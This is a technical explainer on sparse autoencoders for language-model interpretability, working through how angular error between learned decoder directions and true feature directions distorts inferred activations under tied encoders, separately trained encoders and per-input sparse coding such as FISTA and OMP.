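# How Angular Error in Learned Feature Directions Changes Inferred Activations

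## What does it mean for a learned feature direction to be off by an angle?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input. People mostly use the strengths. If a part that seems to stand for French text is strong on some word, they conclude that the language model represents the word as French. But the autoencoder learns each direction from data, and it may differ from the direction the language model uses. The error is the angle between the two directions, and the strengths depend on it.

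### Activations as sums of features

While a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of m numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). This list is the activation vector x, a point in m-dimensional space; m is 768 in the small version of GPT-2 and several thousand in larger models. Most work on SAEs assumes that the model represents a property such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" as a direction in this space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a weighted sum of such directions:

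x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_n a_n, or x = Az for short.

Each a_i is a feature, a direction of length 1. The n features are the columns of the matrix A, which is called the true dictionary, and each column is called an atom. The number z_i is the strength of feature i on this input. Nearly all the z_i are zero on any one input, so z is called a sparse code. The sparsity level, k, is the number of nonzero entries in z.

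The linear model is an idealisation. Real activations contain a remainder that the sum leaves out, and some properties may not fit a single direction. For example, Shi and colleagues discuss days and months, which language models appear to represent as circles in a plane.

The model becomes difficult to invert once n is larger than m. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more features than dimensions must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition. The usual measure of overlap between two unit directions is their cosine, and the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms is the coherence of the dictionary. The coherence is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), a classical result called the Welch bound. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions,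 for which the bound is 0.035. They started with random directions and pushed them apart for 100 steps, but the average feature still has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

Sparsity makes overlap between feature directions tolerable. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, at 120° to one another, so every pair has a cosine of −1/2. Suppose only the first is active, with strength t. Projecting x onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct code. If all three are active with equal strength, their contributions cancel and x is zero, so no method could tell this code from one with no active features.

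### The two directions of a latent

For a real language model nobody knows A or z. An SAE estimates both, in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Its units are called latents to distinguish them from the model's own features. For each latent, the encoder subtracts an offset b_dec from the activation, takes the inner product with the latent's encoder direction, and adds a bias. It then applies a rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. The simplest rule, ReLU, keeps positive results. JumpReLU keeps results above a threshold that training sets separately for each latent. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest results on each input, while BatchTopK selects the largest results across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. A latent fires when its activation f_j is above zero.

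An SAE's L0 is the average number of its latents that fire per input. It can differ from k, which is a property of the data. For example, *SynthSAEBench* trains SAEs with L0 values from 15 to 45 on data with an average of 34 active features.

This takes one matrix multiplication and a cut-off, so the encoder is called one-pass. Classical sparse coding instead solves a new optimisation problem for every input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) compares sparse coding with SAEs.

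The second line of the SAE is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of decoder directions d_j, each multiplied by the activation of its latent. Training adjusts both lines to bring x̂ close to x while keeping few latents active. The training objective does not include A, so if a decoder direction matches a true feature, the match is a by-product of this training.

Each latent therefore has two directions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the encoder direction as the one that determines whether the latent fires, and the decoder direction as what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Liu and Deng measured an average cosine between the two directions of about 0.8 (37°) on the 9-billion-parameter model, and about 0.55 (57°) in its early layers. The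 cosines were even lower in a similar collection for Llama 3.1.

Researchers comparing an SAE with the true features nearly always use the decoder direction. The reconstruction is a sum of d_j's just as the activation is a sum of a_i's, so d_j is the natural candidate for a_i. The encoder direction has no such counterpart, and it can point well away from its feature in order to reduce interference from other features. If two features are 60° apart, the inner product of x with a_1 is z_1 + 0.5 z_2, which includes part of the second feature. A direction perpendicular to a_2 and 30° from a_1 gives 0.87 z_1 with no contribution from z_2, and dividing by 0.87 returns z_1 exactly. When there are more features than dimensions, no direction can in general avoid all the other features, but an encoder can still gain by leaning away from those that interfere most. Since an angle between the encoder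 direction and the feature is not in itself a mistake, "angular error" here refers to the angle between the decoder direction and the feature, which is one.

### Measuring the error

Suppose that latent i is the one that corresponds to feature i, and scale its decoder direction to length 1. If the angle between d_i and a_i is θ, then

d_i = cosθ a_i + sinθ u_i,

where u_i, the tilt, is a direction of length 1 at right angles to a_i. The learned direction is thus part feature and part something else, in the proportions cosθ and sinθ. The straight-line distance between the tips of the two arrows follows from the fact that the squared distance between unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, an identity that Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) also use in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* to turn similarities into distances. Since 2 − 2cosθ = 4 sin²(θ/2), the distance is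 2 sin(θ/2).

| Cosine | Angle θ | Sine (sideways component) | Distance 2 sin(θ/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The third column matters most. At a cosine of 0.95, the learned direction has a sideways component of 0.31, nearly a third of its length, even though the cosine is only 5% below 1. For small angles, the cosine falls only as 1 − θ²/2, while the sideways component, sin θ, grows in proportion to θ. The sideways component is therefore roughly √(2(1 − cos θ)), so halving it requires reducing the gap between the cosine and 1 to a quarter of its size. Reducing the sideways component to 0.01 would require a cosine of 0.99995.

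A cosine of 0.80 between a latent's direction and a feature's is easy to overrate in high dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so 0.80 is overwhelming evidence that the latent is related to the feature. It is much weaker evidence that the latent's direction can substitute for the feature's.

The angle also doesn't specify which way the learned direction tilts. It could tilt toward one other feature, a mix of many, or a direction that no feature uses. This matters because the tilt affects an activation only through the input's component in that direction. On toy data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found decoder directions that were mixtures of several true features when the SAE's L0 was too high or too low, so the tilt there was largely toward other features.

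### Matching latents to features

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so we have to match latents to features before we can measure the angles between them. There are two common ways to do this.

Best matching pairs each true feature with the latent whose direction has the highest cosine with it. One-to-one matching uses each latent at most once and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine, which is usually found with the Hungarian algorithm. The two methods can give different scores. Suppose one latent has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two features, and a second latent has cosines of 0.3 and 0.5 with the same two. Best matching assigns the first latent to both features, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching must also use the second latent, so its best average is 0.70. Best matching therefore overrates a dictionary in which one latent stands in for several features.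 In practice the gap is often small. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of differently seeded SAEs both ways and found the best-match average only slightly higher.

The averages became the field's standard scores for recovery. In 2022 Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested whether a simple SAE could find the features in artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions. It used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which takes each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned feature and averages these values over the true features. By that measure, SAEs with a suitable sparsity penalty recovered the features almost completely, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

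In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) proposed the one-to-one version with absolute cosines. They called it the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which they took from the literature on independent component analysis. On a small artificial problem (16 features, 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time), a TopK SAE scored 0.97 and a standard SAE 0.63. If every latent had the average cosine, these scores would correspond to angular errors of 14° and 51°. MCC is also one of the main measures in *SynthSAEBench*. On that larger and more realistic dataset, Shi and colleagues report averages from 0.56 to 0.79 for trained SAEs.

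For language models, where A is unknown, Song and colleagues compare two SAEs from separate training runs and get about 0.80 for TopK. This gives only limited information about angular error. If two latents stand for the same feature and lie 37° apart (a cosine of 0.80), at least one of them must be 18° or more from the true direction. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, each is about 27° off. But both runs could also tilt the same way, and comparing them would not reveal that shared error.

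The same average can also describe very different dictionaries. A mean cosine of 0.80 could come from one in which every latent is 37° off, or one in which four fifths are perfect and the rest are useless. Some researchers therefore count the features whose cosine passes a threshold. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.95 and reports a second count at 0.90. By the table, a latent that just passes still has a sideways component of 0.31 at the 0.95 threshold and 0.44 at 0.90.

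An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still fail the test, so we can't infer the angles from the reconstruction error. In the same work, which used artificial data with 256 features, SAEs came close to the lowest possible reconstruction error, but the typical feature's best cosine, averaged over runs, was between 0.47 and 0.73 depending on the settings. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. Several designs explained about 70% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, although a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two datasets.

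### Directions and codes are separate measurements

The name MCC has a second meaning, which causes confusion. O'Neill and colleagues define it with Pearson correlations and apply it to both dictionary vectors and codes. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it for the correlation, across samples, between true and recovered latent variables. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) correlates probe outputs with labels for known concepts. The last two scores measure how well activations track the true values across inputs, and don't measure the angle between directions.

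Two latents with similar directions need not have similar activations, and the reverse is also true. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even when reconstruction is perfect, two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion. The first case occurs, for example, when one SAE's latent fires for a feature only in legal documents and another SAE's latent fires for the same feature everywhere else.

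*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that a latent can align closely with a feature and still not fire when the feature is present. In a toy model with 22 well-represented features, every feature had a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. Yet 2 of those latents never fired for their feature in a well-trained SAE, and 17 never did in a degraded one, including some with cosines above 0.99. Some of these failures are an artefact of scoring by absolute value and would vanish if the score kept the sign. Some features come in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions, so a latent aligned with one has a cosine of −1 with the other, which becomes a perfect score once the sign is dropped, although the latent can fire only for the first. The other failures come from the TopK rule, which can set a well-aligned latent to zero when other latents have larger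 activations.

For this reason, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses two separate scores: the mean cosine for decoder directions, and an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, for whether latents fire when their features are present. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths more variable, the mean cosine rose but the F1 score fell for every type of SAE they tried.

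Angular error describes only directions, so its effect on activations has to be derived. It can produce three kinds of mistake. In a spurious activation, a latent fires when its matched feature is absent. In a missed feature, the feature is present but its matched latent stays at zero. In split attribution, one feature's activation is divided among two or more latents with similar directions.

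## How does a tilted direction change what a one-pass encoder reports?

The simplest one-pass encoder, called a tied encoder, uses the same directions as the decoder. Most current SAEs learn separate encoder directions, but the tied case is easier to analyse because the encoder's outputs depend only on the decoder directions and the features.

### Signal and interference

Leave out the offset and the bias for now. Latent i takes the inner product of its direction d_i with the activation x = Σ_j z_j a_j. Substituting d_i = cosθ a_i + sinθ u_i gives

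d_i·x = cosθ Σ_j z_j (a_i·a_j) + sinθ Σ_j z_j (u_i·a_j).

For j = i, the product a_i·a_i is 1 and u_i·a_i is 0, because the tilt is at right angles to the feature. Pulling that term out of the sums leaves

d_i·x = z_i cosθ + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (cosθ a_i·a_j + sinθ u_i·a_j).

The first term is the latent's own signal and the rest is interference. Shi and colleagues split any linear readout the same way, with a third term for any part of the activation that the features don't explain. The a_i·a_j part of the interference would be there even with a perfect dictionary, since the features overlap. The tilt adds the u_i·a_j part.

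The signal scales with cosθ and the leakage through the tilt scales with sinθ, so a small angle reduces the signal only slightly but can cause noticeable leakage.

| Angle θ | Signal lost | Largest leak from one feature at right angles to a_i |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.06% | 3.5% |
| 5° | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 10° | 1.5% | 17% |
| 20° | 6.0% | 34% |
| 30° | 13% | 50% |

The last column shows the worst case, in which the direction tilts straight toward the other feature. The same asymmetry appears in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015), a theoretical paper on dictionary learning. If a learned direction lies at a distance δ from the true one, the reading keeps at least 1 − δ²/2 of its signal. The proof covers the signal in one line, and the rest of it deals with the other features' contributions.

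A tilt can also reduce interference. Suppose a_1 and a_2 have a cosine of 0.30 (72.5° apart). If d_1 matches a_1 exactly, latent 1 reads 0.30 when only feature 2 is active, at strength 1. Tilting d_1 10° towards a_2 raises the reading to 0.46, and tilting it 10° directly away from a_2 lowers the reading to 0.13. Both tilted directions have the same cosine with a_1, so they get the same recovery score.

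### A 10° tilt between two features

When two features are at right angles, nothing leaks between them if the learned directions are exact. If d_2 equals a_2 but d_1 is tilted by 10° towards a_2, then d_1 = 0.985 a_1 + 0.174 a_2.

When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, latent 1 activates at 0.98 and latent 2 at 0. When only feature 2 is active, latent 2 correctly activates at 1, but latent 1 activates at 0.17 even though feature 1 is absent.

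One might have expected the opposite. The direction for feature 1 has moved towards feature 2, so it is tempting to think that feature 1 will now set off latent 2. But a tied encoder computes each reading from one direction only, and d_2 is exact. The tilted latent is the one that misfires, and it does so on inputs that lack its own feature. (Solving for the code on each input places the error differently.)

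The leak grows with the strength of feature 2. When feature 2 is active alone at strength 5, latent 1 reads 0.87. It would read the same if feature 1 were active alone at strength 0.88, so we can't tell from the reading alone which feature caused it. When both features are active at strength 1, latent 1 reads 1.16.

If d_1 tilts away from a_2 instead, the reading is 0.985 z_1 − 0.174 z_2. Feature 2 alone now gives a negative number, which the usual activation functions set to zero. But the reading is also negative whenever z_2 is more than 5.7 times z_1, so the encoder misses feature 1 when feature 2 is strong enough. Tilting d_1 towards a_2 by the same angle produces spurious activations instead.

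### What the activation function does with the leak

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) notes that ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK each output either zero or their input unchanged. They can therefore set a reading to zero, but they can't remove the leak from a reading they keep. If both features are active and latent 1 fires at 1.16, that value still includes the leak.

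The table shows latent 1 from the example, with the tilt towards a_2, under four versions of the rule. "Top-1" keeps only the larger of the two latents.

| Active features (strength) | Reading | ReLU | ReLU, bias −0.2 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.2 | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1.0) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (2.0) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 (1.0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
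| 1 (0.3) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 (0.15) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 (0.3) and 2 (1.0) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0 |

Plain ReLU passes on every positive leak. A bias of −0.2 removes the 0.17 leak, but it also subtracts 0.2 from every correct activation, which is a large share of a weak one. JumpReLU removes the leak without shrinking larger activations. Both methods still give a false activation when feature 2 has strength 2, and both miss feature 1 when it has strength 0.15.

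Top-1 compares the latents with each other, so it handles the first five rows correctly whatever the strengths. It fails in the last row because it keeps only one of the two features present. Setting k = 2 would fix that row, but it would also keep the 0.17 in the first row, because no other latent displaces it. Similarly, in a full-sized TopK SAE, the largest leaks fill the spare slots when an input has fewer than k active features, and weak features are dropped when it has more.

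Raising the threshold removes spurious activations but also deletes weak real ones, and no setting avoids both errors. If feature 2 can reach a strength of Z, the threshold must be at least Z sinθ to keep latent 1 off whenever feature 2 appears alone. Feature 1 alone gives a reading of z_1 cosθ, so that threshold also deletes feature 1 whenever it is weaker than Z tanθ. With Z = 3, feature 1 is lost below a strength of 0.53 at a 10° tilt and below 1.09 at 20°. A lower threshold restores some of these weak activations, but also some of the spurious ones.

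Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every active feature has a strength of at least C, so a threshold of C/2 leaves a margin of C/2 on both sides. Such a gap isn't guaranteed in a language model, where a feature may be faintly present. An encoder still needs a threshold, however. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) shows that when features far outnumber dimensions, a purely linear readout cannot bring all the inactive readings close to zero. Thresholding only requires the total interference on each reading to stay below the margin.

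### Random and aligned tilts

When dozens of features are active, the leak from a tilt adds to interference that would exist without it. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an inner product that averages zero and is typically about 1/√m in size. If k features are active at strength 1, their contributions to an unrelated latent have random signs and partly cancel, so the sum is typically about √(k/m) in size. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude for any unit-length probe. With 768 dimensions and 34 active features, the averages in *SynthSAEBench*, √(k/m) is 0.21.

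This estimate does not depend on the angle θ. If the tilt is random, d_i is still a unit vector with no special relation to the other features. The part of d_i along a_i contributes cos²θ·k/m to the variance of the interference, and the tilt contributes sin²θ·k/m, so the total is k/m at any angle. However, the tilt does reduce the signal. For a feature of strength 1, the ratio of signal to typical interference falls from 4.8 with an exact direction to 4.7 at 10° and 4.1 at 30°.

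A tilt towards one particular feature, here feature 2, causes more false activations than a random tilt of the same size, even though its leak of 0.17 is no larger than the background interference of 0.21. The background changes sign from input to input, whereas the leak is positive whenever feature 2 is active. Suppose the interference is normally distributed and the threshold is 0.63, three times the typical interference. With an exact direction, a latent whose feature is absent then crosses the threshold on about 0.13% of inputs. With a 10° tilt towards feature 2, the rate is 1.5% on inputs containing feature 2 at strength 1, 9% at strength 2 and 30% at strength 3. A random tilt of 10° would leave all these rates close to those for an exact direction.

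A tilt does the most damage when it points towards a common feature. We again ignore the background. If feature 1 occurs on 1% of inputs and feature 2 independently occurs on 20%, then with plain ReLU and a tilt towards a_2, latent 1 fires on nearly 21% of inputs, and feature 1 is present on only about one in 21 of those. If the two features have similar strengths, the latent's strongest activations will still come from feature 1, so anyone who labels the latent from its top examples will think it represents only that feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which studies latents that fail to fire for the features they seem to represent, warns that top examples can mislead in this way.

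The random estimate assumes that interference behaves like unstructured noise. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), it does so when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. When features are strongly correlated, a network can arrange them so that interference adds to the signal. Correlation also changes the effect of an aligned tilt. If features 1 and 2 nearly always occur together, a tilt towards a_2 mostly inflates latent 1's activation on inputs where it should fire anyway, and latent 1 misfires only on the rare inputs that contain feature 2 alone.

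When features have unequal strengths, the variance for random directions is the sum of the squared strengths divided by m, so a few strong features can cause most of the interference. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) extends the analysis to any bounded distribution of strengths.

Training can produce aligned tilts. The mixed latents in *Sparse but Wrong*, for example, contained positive components of correlated features and negative components of anti-correlated ones. By the formula, the positive components make a latent fire too readily and the negative ones suppress it. Components that several latents share also make their directions more similar, and *Sparse but Wrong* found that the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0. Researchers can compute that average without knowing the true features,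 but a high value does not show which latents have tilted or towards what.

### Encoders with their own directions

Even a perfect dictionary performs badly with a tied encoder at this scale. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a false-alarm rate of 0.13% produces about 22 spurious activations per input, alongside the 34 features actually present. An encoder that avoids some of the interference could therefore improve an SAE substantially.

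Let w_i be the separately trained encoder direction of latent i. Its reading is

w_i·x + b_i = z_i (w_i·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (w_i·a_j) + b_i.

The formula no longer contains the decoder direction or θ. In the two-feature example, setting w_1 equal to a_1 makes latent 1 fire correctly despite the 10° error in d_1. The decoder's error affects firing only through training, which fits the encoder and decoder to each other.

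That coupling can move the mistake to a latent whose decoder direction is exact. *A is for Absorption* proves this for a toy case in which feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1, as "dog" occurs only with "starts with D". The SAE can add some of feature 1 to the second decoder direction, making it a_2 + δa_1, and subtract the same amount of feature 2 from the first encoder direction, making it a_1 − δa_2. When both features are active at strength 1, latent 2 reads 1 and latent 1 reads 1 − δ. The reconstruction is

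(1 − δ)a_1 + (a_2 + δa_1) = a_1 + a_2,

which is perfect, and the total activation is lower by δ, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Latent 2 now has a tilted decoder direction and fires correctly, while latent 1 has an exact decoder direction and under-reports its feature. At δ = 1 the tilt is 45° and latent 1 is silent on every dog. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found this pattern in a standard SAE trained on toy data with general and specific features. The latent for a general feature stayed off when the latents for its specific cases fired, and the decoder directions of the general and specific latents were very similar.

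To see how trained encoders deal with interference, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, start from the encoder equation. They write the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus a residual r, and substitute it into the reading of an active latent. In the notation used so far, with f_j for latent activations and the offset left out, the result is

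0 = (w_i·d_i − 1) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·d_j) f_j + b_i + w_i·r.

The sum is the leak from other active latents, and the other terms have to balance it. An encoder can do this by adjusting its bias, changing the length of w_i, or turning w_i until the products w_i·d_j are small. Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on the language model Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and about 40 active, and allowed these adjustments one at a time.

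When the encoder shared the decoder's weights and had only a learned bias of its own, the biases were close to the value that cancels the average leak. But a bias can cancel only the average. In the 10° example, if feature 2 accompanies feature 1 half the time, always at strength 1, the average leak is 0.087. A bias of −0.087 then leaves latent 1 too high by 0.087 when feature 2 is present and too low by the same amount when it is absent. On inputs with feature 2 alone, latent 1 still fires at 0.087.

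Fully separate encoders did better. Pairs of latents that often fired strongly together tended to have decoder directions with positive cosines, but the products w_i·d_j for these pairs stayed close to zero, so large overlaps between decoder directions did not cause large leaks between readings. However, this measurement uses only learned directions. If d_j is tilted away from a_j, an encoder direction perpendicular to d_j still picks up some of feature j.

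Other work is consistent with encoder directions leaning away from their neighbours. In SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions averaged 0.57 (55°) and was lower for latents with close neighbours. *Tree SAE* (2026) derives a similar result for a specific feature that occurs only with a more general one. Training makes the specific latent's encoder direction nearly perpendicular to the general latent's decoder direction, so it is a poor estimate of the specific feature's direction.

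Besides interference, the encoder and decoder directions differ partly because some latents respond to one thing and help predict another. Liu and Deng compared encoder directions in Llama 3.1 8B SAEs with the model's input tokens, and decoder directions with its output tokens. In early layers, many encoder directions matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost no decoder directions matched a coherent group of output tokens. In late layers the pattern reversed. *A is for Absorption* suggests using encoder–decoder differences to detect cases like the dog example, but notes that the differences may have other causes. Given Liu and Deng's results, a large angle by itself looks like weak evidence of such a case.

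How much an encoder gains by tilting its directions depends on whether some neighbouring features interfere more than others. Shi and colleagues consider n uncorrelated features of equal variance whose directions spread evenly through m dimensions. A tied linear readout then has n/m times the squared error of the best separate one, which is a factor of 21 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The best separate readout in this case is the tied one multiplied by m/n, so the whole improvement comes from shrinking the readings. Tilting doesn't help because interference arrives equally from all directions. Real features differ in strength and some tend to occur together, so an encoder can reduce interference by tilting away from the features that contribute most to it.

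A good encoder can also extract a lot of information despite a bad decoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained some baselines with either the decoder or the encoder frozen at random values. When simple classifiers used five latents to detect a concept, these baselines scored only 3–8% below fully trained SAEs. This doesn't show that individual latents fired for the right features, since a classifier can combine several latents that are each partly wrong.

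In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) proved a limit that applies to even the best encoder of this kind. They assume that each feature is either on or off, independently of the others, and that the activation includes Gaussian noise. If a feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, then no single projection of the input, followed by a bias and a function of the result, gives the exact probability that the feature is on.

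When two features overlap, the best direction for reading feature 1 changes with the input, but w_1 is fixed. When the input makes clear whether feature 2 is on, the evidence for feature 1 grows along a_1, with a fixed correction if feature 2 is on. When feature 2 is in doubt, some of what looks like feature 1 may be feature 2, so the evidence grows along a direction that leans away from a_2. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as BatchTopK SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training. It does not cover TopK SAEs, where whether a latent fires depends on all the other readings, or methods that solve for the code separately on each input.

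## Does solving for the best code on each input remove the error?

Per-sample inference avoids the limit that Vafaii and colleagues proved for one-pass encoders. It keeps the SAE's decoder but replaces the encoder with a search, on every input, for the sparse code that best rebuilds the activation. This can remove nearly all the interference between overlapping features when the dictionary is correct, but a tilted dictionary still leaves an error about as large as the one-pass encoder's, in a different latent.

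### Finding the code for one input

Suppose first that we know which latents should be active. Call this set the support, S, and let D_S be the matrix of their decoder directions. Least squares chooses the strengths f_S that bring D_S f_S as close as possible to x:

f_S = D_S⁺ x, where D_S⁺ = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ.

The product D_Sᵀx is the list of readings a tied encoder would compute. The inverse in front of it corrects them for the overlaps between the active latents' directions.

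Take two features 60° apart whose learned directions are exact. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, a tied encoder gives 1 on latent 1 and 0.5 on latent 2. Least squares gives 1 and 0, because the 0.5 came entirely from feature 1, which latent 1 already accounts for. Statisticians call this explaining away. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate it with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain is more likely, and the sprinkler becomes less likely even though the lawn is as wet as before.

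In practice the support is unknown, and the solver has to find it as well. The lasso does so by adding a penalty on the total activation. It minimises

½‖x − Df‖² + λ Σ|f_i|,

where a larger λ gives fewer active latents. FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) is a standard way to solve it. Each step takes the residual x − Df, which is the part of the activation that the current code doesn't yet explain, and computes its inner product with every decoder direction. It moves the code a little way along these inner products, shrinks every strength slightly, and sets the smallest to zero. It also carries over some momentum from the previous step to speed things up.

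When the code starts at zero, the first step computes the same inner products as a tied encoder, but later steps compute inner products with the residual. In the 60° example, latent 2's inner product with the residual is 0.5(1 − f_1), which falls to zero as f_1 approaches 1. The penalty also introduces a small error. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 that is active alone has an inferred activation of 0.9.

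At each step, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the residual, then refits the strengths of all the latents chosen so far by least squares. It stops when it has k latents. Plain matching pursuit skips the refitting. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that this inflates the first latent it picks whenever two active directions overlap. For example, if two latents have strengths 1 and 0.8 and the cosine between their directions is 0.5, plain matching pursuit returns 1.4 and 0.6, while OMP returns the correct values.

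All of this takes far longer than one matrix multiplication. FISTA typically needs 100 to 300 steps per input, and OMP has to choose its latents one after another. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an ordinary SAE's encoder is about 11,000 times faster than OMP.

### The amortisation gap

A trained encoder performs amortised inference, meaning that it is trained once and then computes a code for each input with little compute. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes it produces and the best sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap cannot be zero for an SAE with more features than dimensions if two or more features can be active at once, even where a method that solves for each input separately could recover every code exactly.

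To recover feature strengths exactly, a ReLU encoder must give latent 1 a reading equal to feature 1's strength when feature 1 is active alone. Every other reading must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes it. The same applies when feature 2 is active alone. When both are active, the readings before ReLU add up, so a negative contribution from feature 2 would make latent 1 read too low. That contribution must therefore be exactly zero, and the same reasoning applies to every pair of features. The encoder would then need n independently varying readings, which it can't compute from an activation with only m < n dimensions.

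The theorem's standard is exact recovery of every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues note that it doesn't conflict with earlier results in which an encoder that starts near the true dictionary recovers most codes drawn from a suitable distribution. The theorem proves that a gap exists but doesn't give its size on typical inputs.

They also measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time. With the true dictionary fixed, optimizing each input's codes with the SAE's codes as a starting point gave a higher correlation with the true codes than the SAE encoder or encoders with an extra hidden layer. That correlation was still only about 0.75, so an exact dictionary doesn't guarantee exact codes with this many features in so few dimensions.

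### What a tilted dictionary leaves behind

When the dictionary is wrong, the solver is trying to rebuild x = Az out of the columns of D. Adding and subtracting Dz gives

x = Dz + (A − D)z.

The first term is the input that the learned directions would produce if the true code were z. The second is the mismatch error, the part of the input that the learned directions fail to reproduce even with the correct strengths. If only one feature is active, the mismatch has length 2 sin(θ/2) times the feature's strength, or 17% of the strength when θ is 10°.

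Ordinary noise doesn't grow with a feature's strength, so a strong enough feature stands out from it. Noise of size 0.2 is 20% of a feature of strength 1 but only 2% of one of strength 10. The mismatch error grows in proportion to the feature, so it is 17% of both. *General Deviants* (Herman and Strohmer, 2009) studies this problem for signals measured by an imperfectly known system and calls the error multiplicative noise. This error is also harder to average out than ordinary noise, because it depends on which features are active and how strongly.

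Suppose the solver is told the true support. Least squares then returns D_S⁺A_S z, where z now lists only the active strengths. Since D_S⁺D_S is the identity when the active directions are linearly independent, the error in the code is

f − z = D_S⁺(A_S − D_S)z.

Doubling every strength in z doubles every error.

The two perpendicular features from the tied-encoder example show where the error lands. As before, d_2 is exact and d_1 tilts by θ, but now feature 1 is strong (strength 1) and feature 2 is weak (strength ε). If d_1 tilts towards a_2, then d_1 = cosθ a_1 + sinθ a_2. To match the amount of a_1 in the input, latent 1 must take the value 1/cosθ. This also brings in tanθ of a_2, which latent 2 has to make up for:

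latent 1 = 1/cosθ, latent 2 = ε − tanθ.

If d_1 tilts away from a_2 instead, latent 2 gets ε + tanθ.

At 10°, tanθ is 0.18. If the tilt is towards a_2, a second feature weaker than 0.18 gets a negative value. An SAE with non-negative activations sets that value to zero, so the solved code omits the feature. If the tilt is away from a_2, latent 2 is 0.18 even when feature 2 is absent. The table compares the solved code with the code from a tied encoder, keeping all values non-negative.

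| Tilt of d_1 | Active features (strength) | Tied encoder: latents 1, 2 | Solved code: latents 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards a_2 | 2 (1.0) | 0.17, 1.00 | 0, 1.00 |
| towards a_2 | 1 (1.0) | 0.98, 0 | 0.98, 0 |
| towards a_2 | 1 (1.0) and 2 (0.1) | 1.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 0 |
| towards a_2 | 1 (1.0) and 2 (0.5) | 1.07, 0.50 | 1.02, 0.32 |
| away from a_2 | 1 (1.0) | 0.98, 0 | 1.02, 0.18 |
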